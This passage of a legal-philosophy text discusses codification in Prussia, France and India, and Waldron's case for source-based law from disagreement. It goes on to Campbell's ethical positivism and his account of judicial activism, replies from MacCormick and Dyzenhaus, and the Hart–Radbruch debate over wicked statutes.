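Under the Prussian code of 1794, a judge who doubted what a section meant had to put the question to a royal law commission, without naming the parties. The government dropped this requirement in 1798 and told judges to interpret the code themselves and report its defects. The drafters had from the start required judges to apply the code's general principles to cases that no section covered. The code was therefore incomplete despite its 19,000 sections, and its length made it harder to know and impractical for a father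 to teach to his children. Hobbes had also warned that long laws contain more words to misread.

The French revolutionaries distrusted judges because the old regime's high courts had obstructed royal reforms. A law of August 1790 required courts to apply to the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. This delayed cases and made legislators the judges of pending disputes, because interpreting an unclear clause during a lawsuit over it usually decides who wins.

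The legislature's answer also comes after the parties have acted, which should have troubled Bentham more than most people. A merchant who loses because the assembly has now explained what last year's statute meant is in much the same position as the dog. Bentham might reply that the answer would at least be public and general, so the next merchant would know the rule, but a reported judgment would also tell him.

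The Civil Code of 1804 reversed the policy. Under Article 4, a judge who refuses to decide a case because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of its drafters, thought that no legislator could foresee everything. A narrower form of referral, for cases where lower courts repeatedly defied the highest court, lasted until 1837. Bentham could say that neither country had used his drafting methods, and that judges would have referred few questions to the legislature under a better code. But that would be true only if legislators could foresee nearly all the disputes that will arise, and the Prussian and French experience is evidence that they can't.

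The Indian Penal Code is a better example of what Bentham's ideas could achieve. The historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay led the commission that produced the draft in British India in 1837, working with ideas close to Bentham's. The colonial legislature passed a revised version in 1860, and it remained India's main criminal code until 2024. It covered only crimes, in about 500 sections, with defined terms and short *illustrations* showing how a definition applies. For example, under the section on theft, a man who carries bait in his pocket to lure away another man's dog, intending to take it dishonestly, commits theft as soon as the dog begins to follow him. Macaulay regarded the illustrations as cases that the legislature had decided in advance, and hoped they would leave courts less room to interpret the law in their own way.

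They also answer part of the dog-law objection, because a reader can see how a rule applies before anyone has broken it. But the drafters still needed evaluative standards. Under the code, nobody acts in "good faith" without "due care and attention", and causing harm is no offence if the harm is too slight for a person "of ordinary sense and temper" to complain of. Judges had to decide what those words required, and lawyers soon needed volumes of reported cases alongside the text. The drafters had made one branch of law much clearer, but not complete.

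Clear drafting did not protect the freedom to censure either. In 1870 the colonial government added a section that punished anyone who excited "disaffection" towards it, and in 1922 a court used that section to imprison Mohandas Gandhi for articles he had written. Gandhi pleaded guilty. He agreed with the prosecution about what the law was, but disagreed about whether he ought to obey it and whether India ought to have it.

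## Why want law that can be identified without moral judgment?

Bentham hoped that a clear code would let people plan their lives and monitor their judges. Later normative positivists claim other benefits too. The four main benefits are predictability, coordination, public checking of officials, and respect for citizens who disagree. A statute with an identifiable source doesn't produce any of these by itself, because each also depends on how people read rules and what they do afterwards.

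### Four goods and what each depends on

Imagine a country where landlords and tenants disagree about when it is fair to evict someone. After a long debate, the legislature lets landlords end a tenancy on 60 days' written notice.

*Predictability* means that people can tell in advance how officials will treat them. A tenant who gets her notice on 1 March can count forward to 30 April. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, a leading critic of positivism, described this rationale before rejecting it. In a passage Marmor quotes, he says the state gives fair warning when its use of force depends on "plain facts available to all". This works only if the tenant and the court read the statute the same way and the court follows it. Campbell therefore asks for relatively precise rules that people can both identify and understand without relying on controversial opinions, whereas people could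 identify Montana's old speed rule that way but not understand what it required.

*Coordination* means that people can fit their plans together. The landlord books a builder for May, and the next tenant gives notice on her old flat, each relying on the others to use the same date. Ordinary people have to know the rule and expect one another to act on it, so it isn't enough that a good lawyer could predict what a court would do. The exact number of days often matters less than having a fixed number, and 50 or 70 days would have suited the builder just as well.

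The third good is *public checking of officials*. If bailiffs turn up on day 40, a neighbour or a journalist can see that they came early, whatever he thinks about the justice of evictions. If the statute had said "after a fair period", the bailiffs could reply that 40 days seemed fair to them. Checking also requires that outsiders can see what officials did and act on it through a court, a newspaper or an election.

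*Respect for citizens who disagree* requires judges not to give their own opinions more weight than citizens' votes. Suppose many citizens wanted 120 days but lost the vote. A judge who applies the 60-day rule because the legislature enacted it treats their votes as equal to everyone else's. If she instead substitutes 120 days because she thinks it fairer, she gives her own opinion more weight than theirs, even though she agrees with them. This good depends on citizens having had an equal say in making the law. The Prussian code of 1794 could in principle have provided the other three goods, but not this one, because the king's subjects had not voted for it.

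### Waldron's argument from disagreement

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron argues that lawmaking by a large, diverse elected assembly especially suits people who disagree about basic principles, because it does not hide their disagreement. He restated the reasoning more compactly in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), an article on whether courts should be able to strike down statutes.

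He begins with the need for a common decision. People can disagree forever about the meaning of *Hamlet* without much trouble, but they can't all act on their own views of when a tenancy ends. They need one answer to act on together, even though they will keep arguing after any vote.

People also disagree about justice, mostly in good faith. Two people who both care about free speech may disagree about whether the law should restrict racist hate speech without either being ignorant or wicked. Since it's no use waiting for agreement, they need a procedure that produces an answer without it. An elected legislature provides one. It debates and votes, and afterwards anyone can find out which position won.

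Now suppose that the constitution says an unjust statute is not law. The landlord thinks 60 days robs him of the use of his property, and the tenant thinks it is cruelly short, so each can claim that the statute is invalid. To decide whether either is right, an official must take up the question that divided the legislature. Waldron considers the similar proposal that a legislature's decision should stand except when it violates rights, and objects that people disagree about when a decision violates rights. He credits Hobbes, who used the example of an arbitrator, with the point that a procedure must "settle, not reignite" the controversies that made it necessary.

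The argument gives Waldron a reason for the normative positivism of his 2001 chapter. If officials identify law by its source, the vote can settle what people are to do while they still disagree about whether the vote was right.

The argument has a gap if settlement is all that matters. A country could give one supreme court the final word on whether statutes are unjust. The court's ruling would also supply a common answer, though later than the statute would, and people would be unsure of their legal position in the meantime. A moral test prevents settlement altogether only if many officials may apply it for themselves and nobody can overrule them.

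Waldron needs the argument from respect to justify preferring the legislature. In passages from his book that Eisgruber (2002) quotes in *Democracy and Disagreement*, Waldron says that majority decision gives equal weight to each person's view, and that this is a way of respecting persons. Judges also disagree about rights, and usually resolve their disagreements by voting. So a final court replaces a vote in which everyone is represented with a vote among perhaps nine people.

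Waldron compares this to a parent on a bus deciding whether to discipline her child. Another passenger might make a better decision, but the decision isn't his to make.

Waldron's argument assumes a society with a working democratic legislature and working courts, where most people care about individual and minority rights but disagree about what those rights are. He says the argument may not hold if any of these conditions fails. He also respects the case for something like the British system, in which a court can declare that a statute raises an important question of rights but cannot strike it down. A British judge can therefore criticize a statute on moral grounds, as Bentham's censor does, while it remains in force.

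### Would moral truth help?

Someone might object that there is a true answer about how much notice a tenant deserves, and that judges should find it. In *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron replies that the existence of a true answer makes no difference. *Philosophy and Constitutional Theory* (Murray 2019) explains this reply and criticizes it.

Waldron grants for the sake of argument that *moral realism* is true, meaning that some moral judgments are objectively correct whatever anyone believes or feels. A judge who overrides the legislature is then imposing her belief about the moral facts rather than merely her preferences, but legislators and voters have beliefs about those facts too. Waldron says that without some account of how to tell whose beliefs are more accurate, it still seems arbitrary and undemocratic for a few people's beliefs to prevail over those of the population at large. He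 uses "arbitrary" mainly to mean lacking political legitimacy, although the word can also mean unpredictable or unreasoned.

If the landlord and tenant disagree about the size of the flat, it helps that the flat has a definite size, because both accept what a tape measure shows. They have no comparable way to measure fairness. Jiménez quotes a remark that people only ever encounter moral truth as somebody's controversial view.

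Murray, a moral sceptic, objects that Waldron is mistaken if he means that nobody has offered a way of telling true moral beliefs from false ones. Realists have offered many, and Waldron himself mentions utilitarians who think their theory is progress towards the truth. If Waldron means that none of these methods works, he has taken a position in the debate about realism, which he called irrelevant.

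Waldron can avoid most of this difficulty with a weaker premise, that the disputants don't agree on a method. A utilitarian and a Catholic may each have a method, and one may be correct, but they disagree about which. This is a claim about people, so it doesn't require a position on moral realism. It also fits Waldron's 2006 statement that disagreement is compatible with moral truth, provided the truth isn't so evident that nobody could reasonably deny it.

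On this weaker premise, the existence of moral truths doesn't settle the dispute over evictions, but it could still matter to which institution should decide it. If courts were right about rights more often than legislatures, that would be a reason to give them the last word, even if nobody could agree on which of their rulings were right. Waldron accepts that such reasons, which he calls *outcome-related*, deserve to be taken very seriously. So he has to argue that courts don't do better, or that equal respect matters more than any advantage they have. Murray also asks why the legislators' beliefs should prevail if nobody can show that those beliefs are superior. Waldron can again appeal to equal respect, but that is a moral claim that people can dispute.

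### How small disagreements add up

Even slight disagreement about what rules require can matter when there are many rules. Suppose two advisers, one working for landlords and the other for tenants, read a housing code with 20 provisions. Assume that the chance they agree about what a provision requires, p, is the same for every provision, and that whether they agree on one has no bearing on whether they agree on another. The chance that they agree on the whole code is then p²⁰, or pⁿ for a code with n provisions.

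| Chance of agreeing on each provision (p) | Number of provisions (n) | Chance of agreeing on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | about 36% |
| 0.999 | 20 | about 98% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 37% |

With a 95 per cent chance of agreeing on each provision, the advisers are more likely than not to disagree about at least one of 20. As the last row shows, a legislature that replaces 20 slightly vague provisions with 1,000 very precise ones does almost nothing to reduce the chance of disagreement somewhere in the code. The change may still help in practice, because most disputes involve only a few provisions.

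The result in the first row depends heavily on the assumption of independence. With a 0.95 chance of agreement on each provision, the advisers will disagree about one provision in 20 on average. If every pair of advisers disagreed about exactly one provision, no pair would agree on the whole code. But if 5 per cent of pairs disagreed about everything and the rest about nothing, the chance of complete agreement would be 95 per cent. At 0.999 the assumption hardly matters, since the chance of complete agreement on 20 provisions must lie between 98 and 99.9 per cent.

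People who disagree about one moral term probably tend to disagree about others. Someone with strong views about property is likely to read "fair", "reasonable" and "undue hardship" in the landlord's favour, and someone with the opposite views will disagree with him on all three. Two people who share the same views could then find the code perfectly clear, even though a tenant's prospects depended on her judge's views.

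Placing moral terms in the first row and source-based rules in the second requires evidence about readers, which this arithmetic does not provide.

### Clear moral terms, obscure rules and bad laws

Some moral terms are quite predictable. If a statute forbids landlords to treat tenants cruelly, nearly everyone will agree that it forbids cutting off the heating in January to drive out a family with a baby. A notice period can be much harder to work out if it depends on a schedule that four later regulations have amended, even though calculating it requires no moral judgment.

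Courts can also make a moral term more predictable over time. The legal philosopher Waluchow answers Waldron with a common-law approach to charters of rights, in which judges develop the meaning of the moral terms case by case. A lawyer who has 50 decisions on "fair" notice to consult can give a tenant reasonably good advice. But the first few tenants have to litigate to produce those decisions, which was Bentham's complaint about dog-law.

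Predictability requires readers to agree, and avoiding moral terms is one way to achieve that agreement. It helps most where people's moral views diverge, as they do in Waldron's examples, such as abortion, affirmative action and the rights of criminal suspects. He thinks that people disagree about central cases of these rights as well as marginal ones. Where moral views converge, replacing a moral term with a long list of rules could make the law harder to predict. Jiménez concedes that the full success of his case for a positivist concept of law depends on empirical questions.

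A law can be clear and predictable but still bad, such as a statute that bars landlords from letting to members of a religious minority. H.L.A. Hart described how rules for identifying other rules remedy defects in a simple system of duties. In his 2001 chapter, Waldron read this as an evaluation of law and said that it contradicted Hart's claim to be purely descriptive. Marmor replies that Hart was saying only that such rules make law work better, as sharpness makes a knife cut better without making it morally good. If Marmor is right, clarity is useful to whoever controls the law, including people with terrible aims.

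A clear statute would still help the minority somewhat, because they would know what to avoid and could show the world exactly what their government had enacted. But a decent judge might have interpreted a vaguer law in a way that left them somewhere to live.

The legal philosopher Mark Greenberg argues that settling disagreement is only one of law's aims, along with others such as serving the public good and improving our moral situation. Jiménez answers that settlement has priority, because people can't reach valuable outcomes through law if those who apply it disagree about what it requires. This answer is convincing when agreement breaks down completely, but less so for small losses of certainty, which a legal system can survive and may accept for the sake of fairer results. Montana, for example, kept its "reasonable and prudent" standard in force below its new numerical speed limits,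 and the limits still work.

Coordination is a stronger reason than predictability for wanting law that can be identified without moral judgment, at least where people care more about having one answer than about which answer it is. Hardly anyone has a moral objection to running a notice period from posting or from delivery, but someone has to pick one and publish it. Where people care a great deal about which answer is chosen, some may refuse to follow a rule that everyone understands.

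The public can also still check what officials do, but only in part. Although the neighbour can tell that the bailiffs came on day 40, he can't tell from the statute why the housing inspector visited one landlord six times and another never. If there are 1,000 precise rules, most landlords are probably breaking some of them, so the inspector can choose whom to punish without misapplying any rule.

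### Disagreement about meaning and procedure

A source-based rule still has to be interpreted, for example to decide whether a text message counts as "written notice". Judges who sympathise with tenants may be more inclined to say it doesn't, and the old disagreement about evictions would then continue as a disagreement about the word "written". Waldron makes a similar point about bills of rights. He thinks their bland wording was designed to get around real disagreements, and that judicial review encourages lawyers to present moral questions as questions about what those words mean.

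The normative positivist's best reply is that the dispute is now narrower. The two sides are arguing about whether a text message is "written", and neither can claim that the statute gives tenants 120 days. The legislature can also add a definition. This reply works well for "written" but poorly for "unreasonable", so normative positivists have a reason to care about how legislators draft statutes as well as how judges identify them.

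People can also disagree about the procedure. Some think that courts should have the last word on rights, and others would reject source-based law entirely. The philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that if every disagreement requires a procedure to resolve it, disagreement about procedures requires another, and so on without end. Waldron answers that Christiano hasn't shown this regress to be harmful. He adds that people have to design some procedure anyway, and that they can't avoid considering fairness and participation merely because they will disagree about them too.

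That seems right, but Waldron also says that people who disagree about rights need to share a theory of legitimacy for the procedure that settles their disagreements. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier book as Estlund reads it in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*. Estlund takes the book's emphasis on disagreement to count even against accounts of political authority that rely on a public conception of legitimacy. Americans have argued for two centuries about whether courts should strike down statutes, so requiring a shared theory may be too demanding. In practice, a procedure can settle disputes if most of the losers go along with it, whatever their reasons.

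A tenant who voted for 120 days may believe both that the 60-day rule is wrong and that the court should apply it. The philosopher Richard Wollheim considered this combination a paradox of democracy. Waldron replies that the paradox arises for any theory that covers both what ought to be done and how people should decide when they disagree.

So respect is still a reason for judges to apply statutes they think unjust, provided that citizens really had an equal say. It is a weaker reason where the same minority loses every vote. If a majority votes for a moral test, respect also gives judges a reason to apply that test, which is awkward for normative positivism. Defenders of charters of rights sometimes compare a people that adopts one to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Waluchow finds considerable truth in the comparison, even though people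 disagree deeply about what charter rights imply. But Ulysses knew which danger he was guarding against, whereas voters who adopt a right to "equality" may each have a different danger in mind.

The legislature could also have voted for "a fair period" of notice. A judge who then decided what was fair would be doing what the majority asked, so respect for its vote gives her no reason to refuse. Someone who wants the legislature to choose 60 days instead has to appeal to predictability, coordination or public checking, or else argue that legislators owe voters an answer to the question they were elected to decide.

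## What does Campbell require of lawmakers and judges?

Tom Campbell thought that legislators do owe voters an answer, and that a parliament that votes for "a fair period" of notice leaves part of its job to the courts. He developed this view in *The Legal Theory of Ethical Positivism* (1996) and the essays collected in *Prescriptive Legal Positivism* (2005). He put it most bluntly in his farewell lecture at the Australian National University, published as *Judicial Activism* (2003), where he argued that judges who change clear law to suit their own moral views may be committing treason.

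### The ideal and its name

In *Rewriting Hart's Postscript*, Campbell (2011) argues that officials should be able to tell which rules are valid law without making disputable moral judgments. He calls the test they use the *rule of recognition*, a term he takes from Hart. He argues that the rules that tell people how to behave should also be free of such judgments.

The word "disputable" leaves some room for moral terms that everyone applies in the same way. But Campbell also wants to keep out speculation about non-moral matters. If a statute let landlords evict tenants whenever this would help the local economy, a judge would have to forecast the economic effects, and two honest judges could easily disagree.

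Campbell calls his theory ethical because he defends it on grounds of political morality rather than by analysing the concept of law, and because it works only if officials practise it as a virtue of their office. A judge who dislikes the 60-day rule can usually find a way around it, so tenants depend on her believing that a good judge wouldn't look for one.

Campbell wasn't entirely happy with the name "ethical positivism". In *El sentido del positivismo jurídico (II)* (2004), he admits that it sounds like a theory about ethics, and that "ethics" makes people think of detailed rules of professional conduct. But he had already complained in *Democracy, Human Rights, and Positive Law* (1994) that "normative positivism", the name Waldron prefers, can also refer to a different thesis, that law is a system of norms.

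### Good order and democratic control

Campbell gives two grounds for the ideal. The one he considers weaker is good order, which includes the predictability and coordination that other normative positivists value. General, clear rules also allow *formal justice*, which means treating like cases alike by criteria that existed beforehand, though a dictatorship could have all of these benefits.

Campbell's stronger argument is about democracy. An assembly of several hundred people can decide how much notice landlords must give, but not when each tenant in the country has to leave her flat. When members debate a rule, they have to say openly which groups will gain and which will lose, and he thinks this restrains naked self-interest. Voters control what happens to tenants only if the courts apply the rule, and they lose some of that control if one judge allows 30 days' notice and another insists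 on 120.

This argument supports general rules better than precise ones, because "reasonable notice" is also a general rule. But under that rule, voters can't hold anyone accountable for the length of notice. If a court evicts a tenant after 30 days, she can blame the judge but can't vote the judge out, and her representative can say that he never chose 30 days.

### Duties by office

Campbell places the first duty on legislatures and their drafters, who must enact clear, specific and comprehensive rules that courts can apply and citizens can follow. Where such rules are missing, he regards the legal system as defective and thinks the legislature should repair it. He says his theory isn't aimed primarily at lawyers and courts. His charge of treachery extends to legislators and academics who help to spread standards such as "good faith", "unconscionability" and "reasonableness".

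Campbell requires judges to apply all the relevant clear law and nothing else, even when that law embarrasses the government. In 1950 the Australian parliament passed an act that dissolved the Communist Party and let the executive decide who counted as a communist. The High Court struck the act down the next year. Campbell approves, because he thinks judges, not ministers, should decide whether a particular person falls under a legal category.

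Citizens also have a duty to follow the rules in the spirit in which the courts would apply them, even when they disagree with the content.

Where there is no clear law, Campbell tells judges to start from "no punishment and no remedy". A prosecutor without a clear rule should lose, as Montana's did against Rudy Stanko. Lawsuits between private people are harder, since someone has already suffered a loss and a judge who does nothing leaves him with it. So Campbell lets judges fill gaps if they do no more than the dispute requires and the legislature can reverse them. If a landlord-tenant statute demands "written notice" without mentioning text messages, a judge may decide whether a text message counts, but she shouldn't use the case to announce a general duty of good faith between landlords and tenants.

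### Three forms of judicial activism

Campbell defines a judicial activist as a judge who fails to apply all and only the relevant clear law because of her own moral, political or religious views about what the law should be. Judges who fail to do so merely through laziness or ignorance are not activists under this definition.

*Negative activism* is a failure to apply clear law. Campbell's clearer example is hypothetical. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), the High Court of Australia recognised native title. Campbell says it would have been negative activism if the judges had seen that the law required this but had refused because of the upheaval it would cause. His nearest real example is the earlier court rulings that the land was effectively unsettled when the British arrived. He says these courts misapplied the existing law, because people with their own rules about land already lived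 there. It's doubtful that this was activism by his definition, since the judges seem to have shared a false belief of their time, and he doesn't put the primary blame on them.

*Positive activism* replaces clear law with a new rule. Campbell cites *Baigent's Case* (1994) from New Zealand. Police with a warrant meant for a suspected drug dealer's house searched Mrs Baigent's home instead, and allegedly carried on after learning of the mistake. The New Zealand Bill of Rights Act forbids unreasonable searches but doesn't provide for compensation. The Court of Appeal held that the state could still have to pay it. Campbell objects that Parliament had clearly intended no such remedy.

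That objection is hard to reconcile with Campbell's instruction that judges not search for legislators' intentions. He could answer that an early draft of the bill contained a clause on remedies, and that the clause's removal is part of the context in which anyone should read the act. Still, an act that doesn't mention compensation doesn't clearly forbid it. The court may have filled a gap too boldly, which would put the case under Campbell's third heading.

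Judges engage in *opportunistic activism* when the law is unclear or missing and they go further than they need to. Campbell's example is *Australian Capital Television v Commonwealth* (1992). Parliament had banned political advertising on radio and television during election periods to limit the influence of money. Australia's Constitution has no general right to free speech, but the High Court inferred a freedom of political communication from the Constitution's provisions for elected government and struck down the ban. Campbell agrees that representative government needs some form of free speech, but he says that the Constitution left parliament to decide which form, and that the judges simply preferred the American way of handling election advertising to the British one.

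Campbell classes the decision as opportunistic but shortly afterwards calls it "a very positive form of judicial activism". This inconsistency matters because the classification depends on whether the Constitution clearly left the question to parliament, which the judges and their critics disputed. The ban also came with free broadcasting time, most of which went to parties that already had seats. Someone who shares Campbell's concern for voters' control could reasonably think that the court was protecting that control from the politicians in office.

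Justice Michael Kirby, who was on the High Court when Campbell gave his lecture, took the opposite side. In *Judicial Activism*, a lecture with the same main title as Campbell's, Kirby (2003) compared the return of "old-style formalists" to Brezhnev's old guard coming back after Gorbachev, with all their falsehoods and fictions. If the chief fiction is that judges never make law, Campbell rejects it too. He objects to how much law they make and to what they base it on.

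### Treason without removal

Campbell uses "treason" to mean a breach of trust that undermines constitutional democracy. He thinks most activist judges are trying to be just, and he would count that intention in mitigation but not as a defence.

Yet he opposes removing judges for activism. A government that could dismiss activist judges could use that power against any judge whose decisions it disliked, and the rest would become afraid to rule against it. People need a government strong enough to keep order but have reason to fear one that strong, so independent judges must be able to say when it has broken the law, even though nobody can fully guard against the judges themselves. Campbell thinks immunity from removal makes activism more sinful, because the judge risks nothing and the community suffers the harm. He relies on public criticism and shame to restrain judges, and says that a judge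 who can't in conscience apply a clear law should resign.

The argument against removal is persuasive, but the word "treason" undermines it. Campbell's case for democracy starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about justice, and they also disagree about how judges should decide cases. He considers this objection and answers that such tolerance underestimates the damage, but that doesn't make the people who disagree with him traitors. A government that wanted to purge its courts could also use the word to justify doing so.

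### Reading a text in its context

Campbell needs an account of how judges should read the law in order to say that a judge has departed from clear law. Under his method, *contextual textualism*, the judge looks for what the words of a law meant to people who knew the situation in which it was enacted, including the controversies of the time, the alternatives on offer and the usual conventions for reading such texts.

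*Cole v Whitfield* (1988), which Campbell praises, shows how this works. Section 92 of the Australian Constitution says that trade among the states shall be "absolutely free". Tasmania prosecuted a dealer for possessing crayfish below the state's minimum size, although they came from South Australia, where they were legal.

A *literalist* relying only on a dictionary might conclude that "absolutely free" rules out any restriction, so Tasmania's limit was void. An *intentionalist* would ask what the framers privately had in mind. Campbell replies that a large group usually has no single intention of that kind. Its members approve a text, and voters can hold them responsible for what it plainly means. A judge who takes a strongly *purposive* approach looks for the clause's ultimate aim, perhaps a prosperous national market, and decides the case in whatever way serves that aim.

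The High Court looked at why the clause had been written. It was a response to the colonies taxing one another's goods before federation, so the court read it as a ban on protectionism between states. Tasmania's limit applied equally to its own crayfish, so the court upheld it. The decision abandoned decades of precedent, some of which had used the clause to protect private business from regulation. Campbell's method can be quite disruptive, because it allows judges to overrule earlier judges and return to a democratically approved text.

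Context and purpose are harder to separate than he suggests. He counts a law's purposes as part of its context, and a reader can hardly understand section 92 without knowing what it was for. His rule seems to be that a purpose may help show what the words mean but may not replace them. That rule gives good guidance on how to read a notice period, but less on how to read "absolutely free".

Some critics think that no method of reading can help, because all language needs interpretation and every interpretation depends on the person doing it. Campbell agrees that meanings depend on shared conventions and experience, but denies that this prevents people from sharing them. He adds that anyone who says plain meaning is impossible expects others to understand her, so her claim defeats itself. This refutes the extreme view, but a more moderate sceptic can still argue that people understand "60 days"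 only until a lawyer is paid to make it unclear. Campbell admits that lawyers often do this.

### Common law and the protection of minorities

The common law is a difficulty for Campbell because judges developed it case by case for centuries. He replies that he is offering an ideal, not a description, and that most of the common law's history predates democracy. Defenders of the common law say that it changes safely because it changes slowly. The University of Auckland's *Is 'judicial activism' skewing Treaty law* (2024), written during a dispute over how New Zealand's courts treat the Treaty of Waitangi, argues this on the ground that judges must follow precedent unless they can justify departing from it, which makes their lawmaking cautious and incremental.

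Campbell accepts gradual change by courts if parliament can override it, because legislatures don't have time for everything. But he warns that small steps can add up to a major change that nobody voted for. His example is negligence law, which courts extended bit by bit because insurance made the extensions affordable. In the end, he says, the extensions undermined the insurance. Judges hear from the parties in front of them and know little about the wider effects. Ideally, he thinks, common law would "fade away into constrained statutory interpretation".

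A stronger objection is that majorities sometimes treat minorities unjustly, and that minorities then need judges and a bill of rights. Campbell accepts that majorities sometimes do this. He wants courts to apply general laws fairly, especially to vulnerable people, and parliaments to pass statutes against discrimination. But he opposes letting judges strike down statutes under a broadly worded bill of rights, because he thinks this forces them to become activists who must turn words such as "equality" into definite rules that the text doesn't contain. He also objects that it gives a few unelected people the last word on some of the most important questions of state. His ally James Allan makes a similar complaint in *Oh That I Were Made Judge in the Land* (2002). Allan starts from a country without a bill of rights, where elected politicians decide how to balance rights against one another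 and against the general welfare, and objects to handing those decisions to judges.

Campbell's 2004 article argues that living under clear, democratically made rules is itself a human right, and that parliaments should work out what the other rights require. He cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights' prohibitions on arbitrary arrest, exile and loss of property. He concedes that these prohibitions support his claim more easily for criminal punishment than for law in general.

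Some people would let judges intervene only on behalf of a society's "enduring values". Campbell answers that many old values are far from admirable, and that values shared by nearly everyone won't protect a minority from the majority. These are good points against that test, but they don't help a minority that keeps losing votes. Campbell admits that this problem remains and that people need to look for more democratic solutions.

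Campbell can accept the *Mabo* decision because the judges corrected a factual mistake in applying existing law, and parliament then passed its own Native Title Act. He would have preferred parliament to act first, but it had failed to do so for most of a century. The claimants were fortunate that the old law contained a principle they could use. If a clear statute had excluded them, judges following Campbell's theory would have had to enforce it or resign.

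### Replies from MacCormick and Dyzenhaus

The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick was a sympathetic critic. He had himself argued, on moral grounds, that legislators shouldn't make something law merely because most people approve of it morally. In his response to Campbell, published in *Judicial Power, Democracy and Legal Positivism* (2000), which Campbell edited with Jeffrey Goldsworthy, MacCormick emphasised that rules differ in practical force. Some apply whenever their conditions hold, some allow for exceptional cases, and others leave much to the judge's discretion. In "Reasonableness and Objectivity" (1999), he defended the word "reasonable" for decisions that depend on several factors whose weight changes with the circumstances.

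Choosing how fast to drive in fog is a decision of this kind. No legislature could sensibly list the right speed for every combination of fog, ice and traffic, and Montana's did not try to. Campbell's duty of specificity is more convincing as a demand that drafters use such words only where they have a reason to.

David Dyzenhaus makes a more serious charge in his work on judges under apartheid, where he argued that positivism encouraged them to serve an evil regime. Tucker (2013), in *The Politics of Legal Positivism*, replies that people who offer positivism as a description of law need only show that it's true, whatever its effects on judges. Campbell can't use this defence, because he recommends positivism for its effects. Tucker's other reply is more useful to him. It holds that anyone who judges a theory by its consequences must count all of them, including the benefit Hart claimed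 for positivism, that it helps citizens to see that a law may be valid and still wicked.

One of the cases Dyzenhaus discusses doesn't clearly count against Campbell. In 1963 the South African police detained the lawyer Albie Sachs without trial, under a statute that didn't specify whether detainees could have books. A lower court let him have reading and writing materials. The highest court reversed this in *Rossouw v Sachs* (1964), reasoning that parliament meant detention to make people talk. A judge following Campbell would probably have let Sachs have the materials, because Campbell requires courts to preserve long-established rights unless a statute clearly removes them. The highest court went wrong by going beyond the statute's text to serve its purpose.

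But apartheid also had many clear statutes. Campbell can say that his main ground doesn't apply to them, since the parliament that passed them excluded most of the population. A judge who uses this answer has to decide whether a legislature is democratic enough to deserve her obedience, and that is a disputable moral judgment. Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law*, instead treats law as a moral resource that judges, legislators and the executive share, even in an emergency.

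Lawyers in South Africa also debated whether judges should resign, as Campbell advises. In 1983 the legal scholar Raymond Wacks called on judges with moral objections to apartheid to step down. John Dugard, another South African lawyer, answered that they could do more good by staying and using whatever discretion the law left them. If only judges without such objections stay, people like Sachs may be worse off.

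### When legislatures fail in their duty

According to Rivas (2006), ethical positivists know that most existing legal systems hardly resemble the one they propose. Judges must therefore often work with vague statutes and gaps in the law, so it matters whether the duties Campbell assigns them still bind when legislators have neglected their own.

Judges still have a duty to apply clear law when a parliament has failed to legislate on other matters. For example, tenants can rely on a parliament's 60-day notice rule even if it has failed to legislate on fire safety, and a judge who ignored that rule would only add to the disorder.

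The duty not to make law is weaker, because when parliament has decided nothing, a judge has no democratic decision to override. Suppose a tenancy statute requires "reasonable notice" but doesn't specify a period. Campbell's concern for democracy is a reason for an appeal court to decide the case narrowly and leave parliament to set the period. His concern for order is a reason for the court to set one itself, so that the next tenant knows how much notice is required. He recognises that new judge-made law can make things clearer, but he doesn't say how to choose between the two approaches. If parliament has had years to act and hasn't, it seems better for the court to set a period, as long as parliament remains free to change it.

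In practice, Parliament's freedom to reverse a ruling depends on what the judges were interpreting. It can quickly reverse a ruling on a housing statute, but reversing a ruling on the Constitution normally takes a referendum, and Australians have approved only eight of the 45 changes put to them. Campbell is right to ask judges for more restraint in constitutional cases, even if the gap in the law is just as wide.

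"No remedy" also favours one side. When a landlord's builder floods the flat next door and no statute covers the damage, a judge who dismisses the neighbour's claim has decided that the neighbour pays. "No punishment" works much better, because a state that can't convict anyone has an urgent reason to enact a clear rule, as Montana did. Legislators have no such reason when a single neighbour bears the loss.

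## May a concept of law be chosen for its benefits?

Campbell's duties concern conduct, requiring legislators to write clear rules and judges to apply them. Other positivists have given advice about how to think and speak about law. They hold that a cruel statute is still law if the proper body enacted it, and that people do better to think of it that way because those who don't expect law to be good are more ready to criticise it.

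### A wicked statute under two names

In 1944 a German woman who wanted to get rid of her husband reported him to the authorities for insulting Hitler while home on leave from the army. She had no legal duty to report him. A court sentenced him to death, apparently under statutes against speech that harmed the government or the war effort, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) made the case famous among legal philosophers.

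Suppose one of the couple's neighbours thought these statutes were too evil to count as law, and another thought they were evil but still law. Neither opinion would have changed the text of the statutes, the court's sentence or the fact that the husband was sent to the front. Hart quotes Austin making the same point with the example of a condemned man who objects that his sentence is contrary to the law of God, and whom the court hangs anyway.

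Someone who recommends a concept of law asks people to classify the statutes differently but leaves the statutes and the courts as they are. Repealing the statutes would have changed the legal system, and so would a constitutional rule that let courts strike down cruel ones. Any benefit from a change of concept depends on how people then act. Perhaps the neighbour who called the statutes evil law would have been quicker to hide a deserter, or perhaps the other neighbour would have been. A judge can refuse to apply a statute because it isn't law or because it is law too evil to apply, so his choice of word doesn't determine what he does.

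### Radbruch's conversion and Hart's reply

Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher who had been minister of justice in the 1920s, used to teach that a law's wickedness did not affect its validity and that each person had to decide by conscience whether to resist it. He changed his mind after seeing how easily the Nazi regime exploited the attitude that "law is law" and how little German lawyers protested. He concluded that positivism had helped make the regime's horrors possible, and that a statute which violated basic principles of humanity was not law at all. He hoped that lawyers who believed this would be less willing to enforce such statutes.

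Hart thought it naive to trace German subservience to a belief about legal validity, since Bentham and Austin had held the same belief while working for liberal reforms. He thought Radbruch still gave validity too much importance, because Radbruch wrote as if a rule's being law settled whether people should obey it. If it doesn't settle that, people can condemn the Nazi statutes and still accept that they were law. Hart preferred to call such statutes "law but too evil to be obeyed", because everyone can understand that criticism, whereas denying that they are law starts a philosophical argument.

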